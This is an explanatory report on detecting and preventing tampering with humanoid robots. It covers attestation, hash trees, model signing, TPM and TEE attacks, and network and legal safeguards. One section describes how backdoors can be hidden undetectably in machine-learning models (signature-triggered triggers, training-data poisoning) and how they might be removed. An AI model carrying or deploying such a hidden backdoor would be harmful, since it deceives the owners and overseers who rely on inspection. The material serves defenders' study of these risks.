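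The checker also needs to know that the key belongs to a real TPM. Otherwise malware could create its own key and sign the value 39 with it. Companies that make TPM chips give each chip a certificate confirming that its key is genuine. A Jetson has a firmware TPM, a program in a protected part of the main processor, so somebody has to create a certificate for every robot during manufacturing. NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* warns that without this certificate, outside services have no basis for trusting the TPM.

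One computer can check the report and another can act on the result. *RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a general design with separate roles for the two. In a warehouse, for example, the server that assigns jobs could withhold them from a robot until a separate checking service had approved it.

Like secure boot, a report that covers only start-up can miss attacks on programs that are already running, such as Laflamme's attack over Ethernet.

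### Checking storage whenever the robot reads it

Dm-verity, a Linux feature, checks each block of a read-only storage area when a program needs it. It uses a hash tree, an arrangement of hashes that lets it check each block against one top hash. This avoids the delay of hashing the whole operating system at every start, and it also detects changes that malware makes after startup.

A read-only area of 8 GiB (8 × 2^30 bytes) contains 2,097,152 blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) each. A SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes, so one block can hold 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 hashes.

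| Level | What it holds | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The files | 2,097,152 |
| Lowest hash level | A hash of every data block | 16,384 |
| Middle hash level | A hash of every block in the lowest hash level | 128 |
| Highest hash level | A hash of every block in the middle level | 1 |

The hash of that single highest block is the top hash, which the manufacturer signs. The three hash levels contain 16,513 blocks in total, or about 64.5 MiB, which is roughly 0.8 per cent of the size of the data.

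Suppose an attacker changes one weight in data block 1,000,000, counting from zero. The block's correct hash is in block 7,812 of the lowest level. When the inference runtime reads the altered data, Linux computes its hash, finds that it differs from the stored one, and returns an error instead of the data. If the attacker has also replaced the stored hash, block 7,812 no longer matches its own hash, which is in block 61 of the middle level. The attacker can replace the hashes at every level, but this produces a different top hash, for which there is no valid signature.

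Checking one data block from scratch therefore takes four hash calculations, one for the data and three for the hash blocks above it. Linux can keep hash blocks in memory once it has checked them, so most later reads need fewer calculations. An altered block goes undetected until something reads it, but it cannot affect the robot before then.

*Rockchip Secure Boot* (Zhu, Bian and Wu, 2021), a guide from the maker of the G1's main chip, includes a sample configuration with almost the same proportions. It has 128,983 data blocks followed by room for 1,017 hash blocks, or about 0.8 per cent. The sample, written for Android, restarts the device when it finds a corrupted block. That is reasonable for a tablet, but a humanoid that restarts mid-step may fall over, so a robot's maker would have to choose the response more carefully.

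Dm-verity also has an option that checks each data block only the first time a program reads it, which reduces the load on a slow processor. According to the Linux kernel documentation, this option detects changes made while the system was off but not those made while it is running. A robot that uses it is therefore less protected against changes made through a cable attached during normal operation.

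### Signed models

An engineer can work out what an unfamiliar program does by reading its instructions. As Google (2025) points out, nobody can inspect a model's weights in that way, so the people using a model have to rely on knowing where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since.

OpenSSF, an industry group for the security of open-source software, published a standard in June 2025 for checking that an AI model's files have not been modified. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate signature file that lists every file in the model with its hash. One digital signature covers the whole list. For a walking controller, the list could include the weights and the settings file that controls how stiffly each joint follows its command. The check would then fail even if an attacker changed only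 the stiffness.

The person checking has to specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker can sign an altered model too. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends checking a model each time somebody uses it, not just after downloading it. On a robot, that would mean checking before every load, because an earlier check would not detect a file that malware replaced afterwards over a cable.

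According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1*, which makes and checks the signatures, was released in October 2025 and is still labelled "alpha", meaning an early version. It needs Python 3.9 or later, but the G1's operating system, Ubuntu 20.04, comes with Python 3.8. An owner can install a newer Python or, more safely, run the check on another computer.

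A valid signature proves only that the named signer approved the files. In the scenario behind MuTRAP, the attacker supplies the model and could sign it. *Position* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) proposes that publishers should also be able to prove facts about their training data. That might make some backdoors harder to hide, but the owner would still have to decide whether to trust the publisher.

If an owner trains a downloaded model further on the robot's tasks, the model's weights change and the original signature no longer matches. The owner then has to sign the new version.

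### Attestation of graphics processors

Some graphics processors (GPUs) can produce their own signed reports. NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU announced in 2022, contains a secret key that it can use to sign hashes of its firmware and settings. The checker sends a random number, as with a TPM, and a certificate from NVIDIA confirms that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA GPU.

A correct attestation report proves that the GPU is genuine and is running the expected firmware in the expected mode. It does not verify the model's weights, because the GPU computes with whatever numbers a program loads into it. Checking which model is running also requires a measurement of the software that loaded it.

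This is more useful for robots whose models run elsewhere, such as in the cloud. The GPU in a Jetson is on the same chip as the processor, and NVIDIA's attestation for Jetson covers the start-up software.

### Inputs with known answers

A known-answer test checks the model's outputs rather than its files. An engineer records the outputs for a set of inputs while the model is known to be good, then later sends the same inputs and compares the results.

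The toy balancing model, with weights 20 and 4, gives 4 for a lean of 0.10 that is growing at 0.50. If somebody changed the weights to 10 and 6, the answer would still be 4 (10 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.50), so this test alone would not reveal the change. A second input, with a lean of 0.20 growing at 0.10, gives 4.4 with the original weights and 2.6 with the altered ones. Two suitable tests are enough to determine two weights exactly, but no practical number of tests can determine every weight in a model with billions of them.

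Test results can differ slightly even when the system has not been modified, because different processors and software versions can round numbers differently. The engineer has to allow for these differences, and an attacker could hide a small change within that allowance. Language models also often choose their words partly at random, so the engineer has to switch off this randomness during the test.

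Unlike a file comparison, the test can cover everything between the input and the output. For example, if an altered program reverses the result on its way to the ankle, an engineer who measures the command at the motor gets −4 in the first test. A test with known answers can also reveal a change to the weights in memory, which leaves the file on disk untouched. A few test pictures would have exposed the worst damage in the GPUHammer experiments.

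Backdoored weights are much harder to find this way, because the test inputs would have to include the trigger. If a trigger appeared in one in a million test inputs, 1,000 independent tests would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Passing therefore proves that the model answered those inputs correctly during the test, but gives little evidence about how it would answer others.

### Reading the storage from outside

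If the robot's operating system may be infected, the most direct solution is to check the files without running it. Some robots keep their files on a removable drive, which an engineer can connect to a clean computer set up to read the drive without writing to it. The clean computer then compares the files with the trusted list. Malware on the drive cannot interfere because it is not running.

Engineers can also check the system through recovery mode, without removing anything. Huang and colleagues used this mode to copy a Go2's entire storage over USB, and a defender could inspect the software with the same method an attacker would use to steal it. NVIDIA's *Jetson AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano Boot Flow* describes a mode in which a connected computer sends start-up software straight into the Jetson's memory. An engineer could use this to start a small, clean version of Linux and hash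 the drive from there.

Secure boot and disk encryption also make inspection harder, because the clean software must have the right signature to start and the storage can't be read without its key. An engineer who wants to inspect robots offline therefore has to arrange access with the manufacturer before anything goes wrong.

### Reinstalling the software

Reinstalling from a trusted copy replaces the files without showing whether anyone had changed them. It also destroys the evidence, so an engineer who wants to know what happened should copy the robot's storage first. Engineers should download the installation files and check their signature or hash on a computer other than the laptop that may have infected the robot.

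The owner also has to choose a method that covers the firmware. According to OE4T, the newer Jetson Thor has one option that rewrites only the system drive and another that rewrites only the chip holding the start-up firmware.

The trusted copy can also be out of date. NVIDIA has owners of its Jetson developer kits install version 7.2.1 of the JetPack software and then update over the internet to get 7.2.2, a recent version. The robot is therefore briefly online without the latest fixes. After the update, and before anyone restores old models or settings, the engineer can make a new list of hashes for later comparisons.

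### Seals and circuit boards

A tamper-evident seal is a sticker or tag that is hard to remove without visible damage. Each seal should have its own number, and the owner should photograph it in place, since an attacker could otherwise replace it with a new one. An intact seal across the joints of the case is evidence that nobody opened the robot there, but someone could still have connected a computer to an external port without disturbing the seal. An owner worried about brief connections can cover the ports and seal the covers.

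An engineer opens the case and compares the boards with photographs from a robot known to be unmodified, looking for extra components, new wires and replaced chips. This is how engineers find hardware that no software check would list, such as a hidden voltage-glitching circuit. A replaced chip is harder to recognise on the G1 because the robot lacks tamper-evident packaging. Visual inspection cannot reveal altered firmware inside a chip that looks normal.

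### What robot computers support in 2026

The Jetson family has the most complete support. NVIDIA added a firmware TPM to the Orin computers in JetPack 6.1. The newer edition of NVIDIA's *Firmware TPM* lists the Thor, AGX Orin, Orin NX and Orin Nano series. The module in a G1-EDU belongs to one of these series. NVIDIA suggests comparing the results with the expected values by hand or with an attestation program such as Keylime.

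But a manufacturer has to set this up, which can be difficult. In *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, a discussion on NVIDIA's forum that continued into January 2026, the developer nik01flink describes trying to use measured boot on an Orin Nano. He had burned the fuses, encrypted the disk and rebuilt the start-up software. After several attempts, including one to correct a mismatch between two software versions, the TPM worked as soon as Linux started, but the registers that should have recorded the start-up contained only zeros. The discussion gives no solution.

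Zeros in all those registers mean that no stage has recorded anything. If an engineer saved these zeros as the expected values, the check would pass after every restart, however much an attacker had changed. It therefore helps to alter one component on purpose during development and confirm that the check fails.

A legitimate update could also cause a healthy robot to fail attestation. NVIDIA warns that the TPM produces one type of identity key differently starting with Jetson Linux 38.4, so a robot upgraded from 36.4.4 may need a new certificate to pass.

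Rockchip's RK3588, the main chip in the G1, comes with fewer ready-made checks. *Secure Boot on Rockchip RK3588* (2026), from the embedded-Linux company Pengutronix, explains that the chip verifies only the bootloader and leaves every later check to the device's manufacturer. The guide by Zhu and colleagues shows how to continue the checks with dm-verity on Android. It also warns that unless the manufacturer turns on strict unlocking, someone connected to the bootloader's service mode can unlock the device, which then starts even if its checks fail.

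A firmware TPM for the RK3588 still looks experimental. *U-Boot RockChip*, the programmer 0mniteck's own version of a common bootloader, lists TPM support and measured boot as goals and marks the RK3588 as in testing. A robot's maker could instead add a separate TPM chip to the board, but would have to connect it to the start-up software.

| Method | Jetson Orin and Thor | Rockchip RK3588 |
|---|---|---|
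| Comparing files | Available to anyone who can read the files | Available to anyone who can read the files |
| Measured boot and attestation | NVIDIA supplies a firmware TPM; the robot's maker has to enable it and install certificates | Experimental, or with an added TPM chip |
| Hash tree (dm-verity) | Part of Linux; the robot's maker has to set it up | Part of Linux; Rockchip documents it for Android |
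| Signed models | Software only, so it also works on another computer | Software only, so it also works on another computer |
| Offline reading | Removable drive on some robots, or clean software sent over USB | Recovery mode over USB, as on the Go2 |

A G1-EDU contains both kinds of computer. Its maker could in principle use NVIDIA's software to provide attestation for PC2, but PC1, which controls the robot's motion, would need more work. An owner could not tell from a good report from PC2 whether PC1, the computer Laflamme took over, had been modified.

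## What can these checks miss?

A robot can pass all of these checks and still be infected. The malware may have arrived after the check, for example, or the copy used for comparison may already have contained it. Engineers have ways to address each gap, but some work only on simple devices, and others must be set up in advance.

### Malware that arrives between two checks

An attestation report describes a machine's software at one moment. *CASU* (2022), a paper on protecting small embedded devices, explains that malware can infect a device after one check, run, and then erase itself and restore the original software before the next check. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

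Suppose a server checks a robot every 60 minutes and the malware needs 10 minutes to finish its task. If the malware arrives at a random time, the chance that a check catches it is 10 in 60, or one in six. An attacker who knows the schedule can time the malware to run between checks, which reduces the chance to zero, so checks at unpredictable times are better.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) proposes RATA, a small hardware addition that records when the device's program memory last changed. No software can alter the record, and the device includes it in its signed report. If the owner last installed an update in March and the record shows a change this morning, something has interfered with the device, even if its software is now back to normal. *CASU* describes a stricter design that blocks every change to a running device's program memory except an authorised update.

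Both designs are for low-end devices, so they might suit a robot's motor controllers better than its Linux computers. RATA would also miss an attack that changed data but not programs.

On the Linux computers, IMA and dm-verity keep checking files after start-up, but malware injected into a running program may never exist as a file. A restart removes such malware, so a check made just after a restart is more reliable than one made after the robot has been running for weeks. However, the restart also destroys any evidence in memory, and an attacker who can repeat Laflamme's Ethernet attack could regain access within seconds.

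### Malware that steals the attestation key

Hristozov, Wettermann and Huber (2022) showed in *A TOCTOU Attack on DICE Attestation* that malware can sometimes survive a restart and still pass attestation. DICE is an attestation standard for small chips that don't have a TPM. At each start, the chip computes its attestation key from a built-in secret and the hashes of its firmware. Altered firmware produces a different key, which the checking server rejects.

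Once the chip's main program has started, it can read the key. Malware that infected the chip at that point could save the valid key and alter the firmware to use the saved copy after every restart. The server would then accept reports from the infected device.

The researchers demonstrated this over a Bluetooth network on one type of microcontroller, using a programming error they added themselves, so the test shows a weakness in the design rather than in any particular product. They suggest two countermeasures: secure boot, which would prevent the altered firmware from starting, and firmware updates, which change the hashes and make the stolen key out of date. A TPM doesn't have this weakness because it signs reports internally and never releases the key to other software.

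### A system that returns the expected answers

A rootkit can keep clean copies of the files it has altered and use them to pass a hash check, even one that includes a random number. If the engineer requests the hash of 7141 followed by the weights file, the malware can compute the correct hash from the clean copy. External read-out and a record signed by a TPM are still the reliable ways to detect the alteration.

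If neither is possible, an engineer can time how long the robot takes to answer. *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* discusses Pioneer, a system that gives the machine a calculation designed to take longer if malware is hiding itself. For example, if an honest machine needs one nanosecond per step and the malware adds a tenth of a nanosecond, a billion steps take 1.1 seconds instead of 1.0. The engineer needs detailed knowledge of the robot's hardware and has to disconnect the robot from every network, because otherwise a faster computer elsewhere could do the calculation for it.

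### A report from the wrong machine

Malware can also pass the checker's random number to a clean machine and return that machine's report, which Parno calls a cuckoo attack. In the toy attestation example, the clean machine's TPM would sign 7141 together with the expected register value of 39. The signature is valid and the report is new, but the report describes a different machine. The TPM's certificate confirms only that the key belongs to a genuine TPM.

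Disconnecting the robot from the network is not enough to prevent this attack. Parno points out that an attacker with physical possession of the other machine could extract its TPM's secret key and put the key in the malware, which could then imitate the TPM without a network connection.

The best defence is to know each robot's key in advance. A warehouse owner could record the keys when the robots arrive, before connecting them to anything else, and accept a report about robot 12 only if it is signed with robot 12's key. Parno also discusses having manufacturers print a hash of the key on the case, although an attacker could cover the label with another one. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a related defence in which a protected program derives a key specific to the machine it runs on. If malware forwards the request to another machine, the program there derives a different key and the check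 fails.

A list of keys does not help if somebody takes the genuine machine away and leaves an impostor that forwards questions to it. *Catching the Cuckoo* (Fink, Sherman and colleagues, 2017) considered this attack on public kiosks and tried to detect it by the delay that forwarding adds. Parno had earlier considered timing limits impractical, because a TPM took half a second or more to sign and the time varied, which could hide the delay.

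Fink and colleagues timed runs of 200 exchanges, with each run taking about two and a half minutes, and compared the total times. They calculated that forwarding would go unnoticed only if it added less than about 0.82 milliseconds to a run. The attacker would need a 14.8-gigabit connection for that.

The calculation is optimistic. Fink and colleagues timed the TPM and the smart card that queried it separately, and never tested the whole system. The TPM's timings also fell into groups about 4 milliseconds apart, nearly five times the permitted delay, and the calculation used only the largest group. They expected false alarms, and a busy robot's timings would probably vary even more.

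Replacing a whole humanoid would be hard to do unnoticed, but someone who opened its case might be able to replace one of its computers.

### Attacks on the hardware that signs the report

Someone who extracts a TPM's signing key can forge its reports. *faulTPM* (Jacob, Werling and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on the firmware TPM in AMD's Ryzen processors, which runs on a small security processor inside the main chip. The researchers disturbed that processor's power supply while it was checking a key, which let them run their own code and obtain a secret unique to the chip. With that secret, they could decrypt everything the TPM had stored. Two of the researchers also used this method on Tesla's Autopilot computer.

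The attack worked on one laptop processor and two desktop processors. The secret never changes, so an attacker who returns later only has to read a storage chip on the main board, and repeating the attack takes about 15 minutes. The attack also unlocked disks protected only by the TPM. A robot that starts without anyone typing a password might protect its disk this way.

TEE.fail, disclosed in October 2025, attacks trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor whose contents even the operating system should not be able to read. The processor encrypts their data in memory, but on current server chips the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. An attacker who learns that 5 at a certain address becomes 83 can therefore recognize a later 83 at that address as 5.

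In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a device on the memory connection to build a dictionary of such results, and worked out a key that Intel processors use for attestation. They could then sign false reports for unprotected software. They also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, a relay attack like Parno's.

| | faulTPM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attacked | Firmware TPM in AMD Ryzen processors (Zen 2 and Zen 3) | Intel and AMD server processors with DDR5 memory |
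| Cost of equipment | About $195, more than half of it for contact probes | Under $1,000, using second-hand parts |
| Access needed | Contacts on the main board and many restarts | A device between a memory module and its slot, and control of the operating system's kernel |
| Time | Two to three hours with practice | Three or 15 minutes, depending on the account |
| Situation | Opened robot | Opened robot, or an opened server that runs its model |

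The three-minute figure for TEE.fail comes from a news report quoted in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025). A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, gives 15 minutes. Either way, someone has to build the equipment and prepare the attack beforehand.

A visitor with a cable could not carry out either attack through an external port. But after either one, an attacker with the key can forge reports from anywhere, even long after the case is closed. Neither team tested a Jetson or an RK3588, and the firmware TPMs on those could have other weaknesses. Bittner and colleagues had already used voltage faults against an older NVIDIA chip.

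No software update can fix the affected AMD chips. For keys that must never leave the TPM, Jacob and colleagues recommend a separate TPM chip, although an attacker may be able to eavesdrop on the wires connecting it to the processor. Both manufacturers leave customers to defend themselves against physical attacks like TEE.fail. Intel continues to exclude such attacks from its security guarantees in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announces no plans for a fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

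In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes checking who looks after the machine. The owner signs the unique ID number of every processor kept in a guarded building, and the checker accepts a report only if it contains one of those numbers. A report forged with a key stolen from a machine outside the building would fail because the key is tied to that machine's ID. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests.

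This suits a data centre that runs a robot's model. It is much less useful for the robot itself, which is not in a guarded building when it walks around a shop or a street.

### When the trusted copy is bad

Comparing files with the manufacturer's originals cannot reveal malware that was already in the originals. Reading the manufacturer's source code, the text that its programmers wrote, may not reveal it either. Thompson explained why in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984).

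A compiler is the program that turns source code into a program the processor can run. Compilers have source code too, and an existing version of a compiler usually compiles the next one. Thompson's argument goes like this:

1. Somebody alters a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret way in. Anyone who reads the login program's source code will find nothing wrong, but the change is visible in the compiler's own source code.
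2. The attacker adds another change, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both changes into the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and restores the compiler's original source code.
4. From then on, the clean source code produces an altered compiler, which produces an altered login program. Nobody can find the cause by reading either program's source code.

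Thompson really did this, according to thaliaarchi's notes *Trusting Trust*. A colleague discovered it because a mistake made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) quotes Thompson's warning that such changes become harder to detect in lower-level software.

If a robot manufacturer had a compiler like this, it would sign the altered software and publish its hashes, and every robot would pass.

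Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offers a reply that uses a second, independent compiler. Call the suspect compiler A and the independent one B:

1. Use B to compile A's source code. The result is a new compiler, A1.
2. Use A1 to compile A's source code again. The result is A2.
3. Compare A2 with the suspect compiler A, bit by bit.

A1 will differ from A because a different compiler produced it. But if A matches its source code, A1 and A should do the same job, so they should produce identical output from the same source code. If A contains a hidden change that B lacks, A2 will not contain that change and so will not match A.

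The method requires a compiler that always produces the same output from the same input. It can miss a change if B contains the same change, and it doesn't detect malware written openly in the source code, so somebody still has to read that code. A robot's owner usually can't use the method because the manufacturer rarely provides the source code for everything on the robot.

If the manufacturer publishes neither hashes nor installation files, the owner can compare a newly delivered robot only with another robot of the same model, which may also be infected. A list of hashes made on the first day can still reveal later changes, but if the robot arrived infected, the malware will be on the list as an approved file.

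### Unchanged weights can still be harmful

A model with a valid signature can still contain a backdoor, and inspecting the weights may not reveal it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves two results about how well an attacker can hide a backdoor.

The first applies to an inspector who can test the model but not look inside it. The attacker hides a signature check in the model, which then misbehaves only when an input carries a valid signature. In the toy version of RSA, the model could compute the hash of a picture and look for a signature in the last digits of certain pixels. A picture with the hash 9 would need the signature 15, because 15 cubed is 3,375, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 33. The attacker can calculate 15 with the secret number 7. With a real signature method, anyone else would have to forge a signature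 to find a trigger, so testing millions of ordinary pictures would be useless.

An inspector who examined the model's calculations might notice a signature check. The other result covers that case, but only for a simple type of model that keeps a set of random numbers fixed and trains the part that uses them. The attacker uses the required training method and data, but chooses numbers that look random and contain a hidden pattern. Even with all the weights and the training data, an inspector cannot distinguish this model from a clean one.

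Both results rely on the standard cryptographic assumption that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any practical computer to solve. Nobody has proved this, but much of the world's encryption and many digital signatures depend on similar assumptions. The second result also comes from a setting very different from a robot model with billions of weights. It shows that no inspection method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor, but it is not evidence that anyone has hidden one in a robot this way.

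#### Backdoors planted through training data

Some backdoors cannot be hidden this well. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples, which tell it how to respond. If training can teach the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn what the trigger is through the same training. If the trigger is too hard for the defender to learn, the model can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work.

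Kaneko's experiments on four language models agreed with the proof, and no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But to reconstruct a backdoor, the defender needs examples that contain the trigger, and an owner who doesn't suspect a backdoor has no such examples. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who write the weights directly, and somebody who replaces a model file over a cable could have prepared the file by any method.

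#### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2025) describes another approach, using a suspect model without triggering the backdoor. It works when the correct answers follow certain simple mathematical rules, as they do for the toy balancing model with weights 20 and 4.

Suppose a backdoor makes that model output −4 instead of 4 when the lean is exactly 0.10 and growing at 0.50. The owner can find the correct torque without giving the model that input. The owner picks two random numbers, say 0.07 and −0.20, and adds them to the lean and its growth rate, which gives 0.17 and 0.30. The model's output for these values is 20 × 0.17 + 4 × 0.30 = 4.6. For the random numbers alone, it is 20 × 0.07 − 4 × 0.20 = 0.6. Subtracting gives 4, the correct torque. The owner can repeat this with other random numbers in case one of the inputs happens to set off the backdoor.

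Nobody knows of a rule this simple for recognising a cup or deciding how to pick it up. If you add random numbers to a camera image, the difference between the model's two answers doesn't give the right movement. For now, this defence works only for simple calculations, so the owner of a large robot model still has to rely on whoever trained it.

### What "verified" can mean

No check can prove that a robot is free of malware. An engineer can say only that a check found no change in particular components at a particular time, assuming that the hardware used for the check reported their state accurately.

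Suppose an engineer removes the drive from a G1-EDU's PC2, reads it on a clean computer, and finds that every hash matches the list made on delivery. This shows that PC2's stored files are the same as they were on delivery, provided that the drive's own firmware returned its real contents. It doesn't cover PC1, the cameras' firmware, or anything that was in memory before the robot was switched off. If the engineer's report lists what was checked, when, and against which copy, the next person can see what still needs checking.

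## How should a robot be connected, and what should follow an unexplained connection?

No check can rule out malware completely, so owners have good reason to limit what people can plug into a robot. Most of the precautions are cheap to buy. Their main drawback is that they also hinder people who repair the robot or do research on it.

| Precaution | What it blocks | What still gets through | Cost |
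|---|---|---|---|
| Charging through power-only contacts | Malicious chargers | Attacks through other ports | No updates or logs over the charging cable |
| Locking, covering or switching off unused ports | A visitor with a cable | Someone with the key or tools | Slower repairs |
| Accepting only approved USB devices | Unknown keyboards, sticks and network adapters | Devices that imitate approved ones; anything over Ethernet | Somebody has to approve every new sensor |
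| Locking recovery and debug modes | Unapproved changes to storage during a restart | Attacks on running software | A broken robot is harder to revive or inspect |
| Using one dedicated maintenance computer | Malware on developers' everyday laptops | Malware that reaches the maintenance computer | Developers can't use their own laptops |
| Scanning memory sticks | Known malicious files | New malware, altered stick firmware, backdoored weights | A few minutes per stick |
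| Sending logs over a one-way link | Anything the receiving computer tries to send back | Attacks through other ports | Extra hardware, and no updates over that link |
| Changing default passwords | Logins with the factory password | Flaws that need no password | Somebody has to store the new passwords safely |
| Putting the robot in a separate network zone | Unapproved traffic to and from other networks | A laptop plugged straight into the robot | Cloud models and remote repairs need exceptions |

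### Limiting what a cable can do

USBGuard, a free program for Linux, keeps a list of approved USB devices. When somebody plugs in a device, the program checks its description and port against the list, and the kernel leaves the device unusable unless a rule allows it. An owner could allow one camera on one port and block every keyboard. USBGuard would also have blocked the imitation webcam in the Belgrade attack, unless the list included that model, because the webcam's driver would never have started. The kernel still has to read each device's description, so an error in the code that reads it would remain a risk.

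A one-way link, or data diode, usually has a light source on one side and a light sensor on the other, with nothing that can send light back. A robot can send its logs through this link to an office computer, and malware on that computer has no path to the robot. The robot gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send everything more than once. If one message in a thousand is lost at random, sending each twice reduces the loss to one in a million.

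NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) is a two-page guide to using memory sticks and other drives around industrial equipment. It advises organisations to buy their own drives, treat all others as untrusted, scan drives before and after use, and reformat them before moving them to different equipment. If a machine only needs to read a drive, write-protecting the drive stops malware on the machine from copying itself there. Options for blocking unneeded ports include software settings, locks and epoxy resin, which is cheap but leaves the port unusable for later repairs.

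The guide covers only storage drives, but the port that matters most on a G1 is Ethernet. Owners can apply the same reasoning by using one computer only for robot maintenance, not for email or web browsing. However, malware on that computer could reach every robot it services, as Stuxnet reached industrial controllers through engineers' PCs.

### A zone of its own

*Cybersecurity of humanoid robots*, from CIIRC, a robotics institute at the Czech Technical University in Prague, recommends treating the G1 as an untrusted machine. In the recommended setup, the robot has its own network zone behind a firewall that allows only approved traffic. Its AI models run on a local computer in the same zone, and a central server collects the logs. The institute also advises owners to record the robot's network traffic when they first start it, so they can compare later traffic with it.

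A firewall cannot stop a laptop plugged straight into the robot from loading malware, because the cable bypasses the firewall. But the firewall can make the malware less useful afterwards by keeping it from reaching the attacker's server or the office network.

The institute also considers keeping the robot offline. This best protects against data leaks, but the owner loses updates, remote management and some AI functions. It protects less well against infection, because Laflamme's attack also works over the robot's own Wi-Fi.

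ZHAW's *How secure are robots?* describes how a Swiss university protects its G1 research robot. The roboticist Jorge Pena Queralta says the university keeps it off the internet, stores it safely and never leaves it alone, because someone could access its Ethernet ports. He also says the UniPwn flaw doesn't affect the robot because nobody there uses Bluetooth. This claim is less convincing, because an unused radio may still respond to strangers. Permanently disabling the radio, he says, would require removing the hardware or hacking into the robot.

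### Should owners be able to modify their robots?

A university should be able to switch off a radio in its own robot without having to break into the robot. Owners who can modify a robot can also remove services they don't use, keep it secure after the manufacturer stops supporting it, and inspect its storage for malware. They may also be able to repair flaws themselves, which would be useful on a G1-EDU while its chatbot flaw has no confirmed public fix. Much of what is known about robots' security comes from people who took robots apart or broke into them without the manufacturer's help.

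Manufacturers often make this difficult. According to CIIRC, Unitree's warranty ends if someone opens or modifies the robot without permission. Researchers tried to stop the G1 from sending data to outside servers, but its master service restarted the programs they had shut down. An owner who replaces the firmware also loses Unitree's app and updates, and has to maintain the software alone.

A manufacturer can address the objections to modification without locking the robot completely. The objections are that a robot open to its owner may be open to everybody, and that an owner could remove a speed limit that protects other people. The manufacturer can let owners add their own signing key, using a switch inside the case, so that secure boot accepts the owner's software and still rejects a stranger's. Many PCs already let owners add keys. It can put the speed limit in a separate safety controller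 that stays locked while the owner changes everything else.

### Standards and law

In IEC 62443, a family of international security standards for industrial control systems, a zone is equipment grouped by risk, and a conduit is the communication between zones. An organisation assesses the risks of each zone and conduit and sets a target security level for it. A robot and its maintenance computer could form one zone, with a firewall controlling the conduit to the office. An uncovered Ethernet port would then be a second, unassessed conduit.

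ISO 10218 is the safety standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the new edition of the standard's first part, includes cybersecurity in its requirements for the robot's design and instruction handbook. ANSI, the US standards institute, says the cybersecurity requirements apply only where they affect the robot's safety. According to ELE Times, an electronics magazine, the standard now requires a cybersecurity risk assessment and refers to another document that relies on IEC 62443. But ISO excludes consumer products, medical robots and service robots in public places from the standard, so it doesn't cover a humanoid in a home or a shop.

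The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers many of the robots that ISO 10218 leaves out. It applies to most products that contain software and that people can be expected to connect to another device or network. A physical connection counts, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). The Act exempts some products, including motor vehicles and medical devices, so other rules apply to self-driving cars.

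Reporting duties under the Act began on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are actively using, even in products already on sale. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem and a fuller report within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month of the fuller report for an incident.

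A flaw with no evidence of malicious use does not trigger these duties by itself, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026), so the deadline for meeting them doesn't start when a researcher breaks into his own robot, as Laflamme did.

The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws. From then, new products must go on sale without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings, and must let the user restore their original state. Danish Standards (2025) also lists duties to limit external interfaces, such as ports, and to record access and changes. A manufacturer that breaks the main requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

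Robots placed on the EU market before that date are exempt from the design requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them, so many robots with poorly protected ports could stay in use for years. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on what counts as a substantial modification, although the risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding.

One clause requires manufacturers to protect programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", which suggests that changes the owner wants are legitimate. An owner's signing key would fit this wording, but the clause doesn't require manufacturers to offer one.

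### Two minutes with an unknown laptop

Suppose a security camera shows somebody connecting an unknown laptop to the Ethernet port of a running G1-EDU for two minutes. Nobody restarted the robot or opened its case. A gigabit connection can carry 100 MB a second, enough to copy 12 GB in two minutes, and Laflamme's attack took only five messages. The short time doesn't rule out an infection, but it makes it very unlikely that anybody tampered with the circuit boards while the laptop was connected.

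#### Before switching the robot off

People should first move out of the robot's reach. Malware could make the robot ignore a stop command from an app, so the safest stop is one that doesn't depend on the main computer. Before cutting the power to a standing humanoid, someone should support it with a hoist if it is safe to do so. If the robot is already moving dangerously, stopping it matters more than preventing a fall, as long as nobody is underneath.

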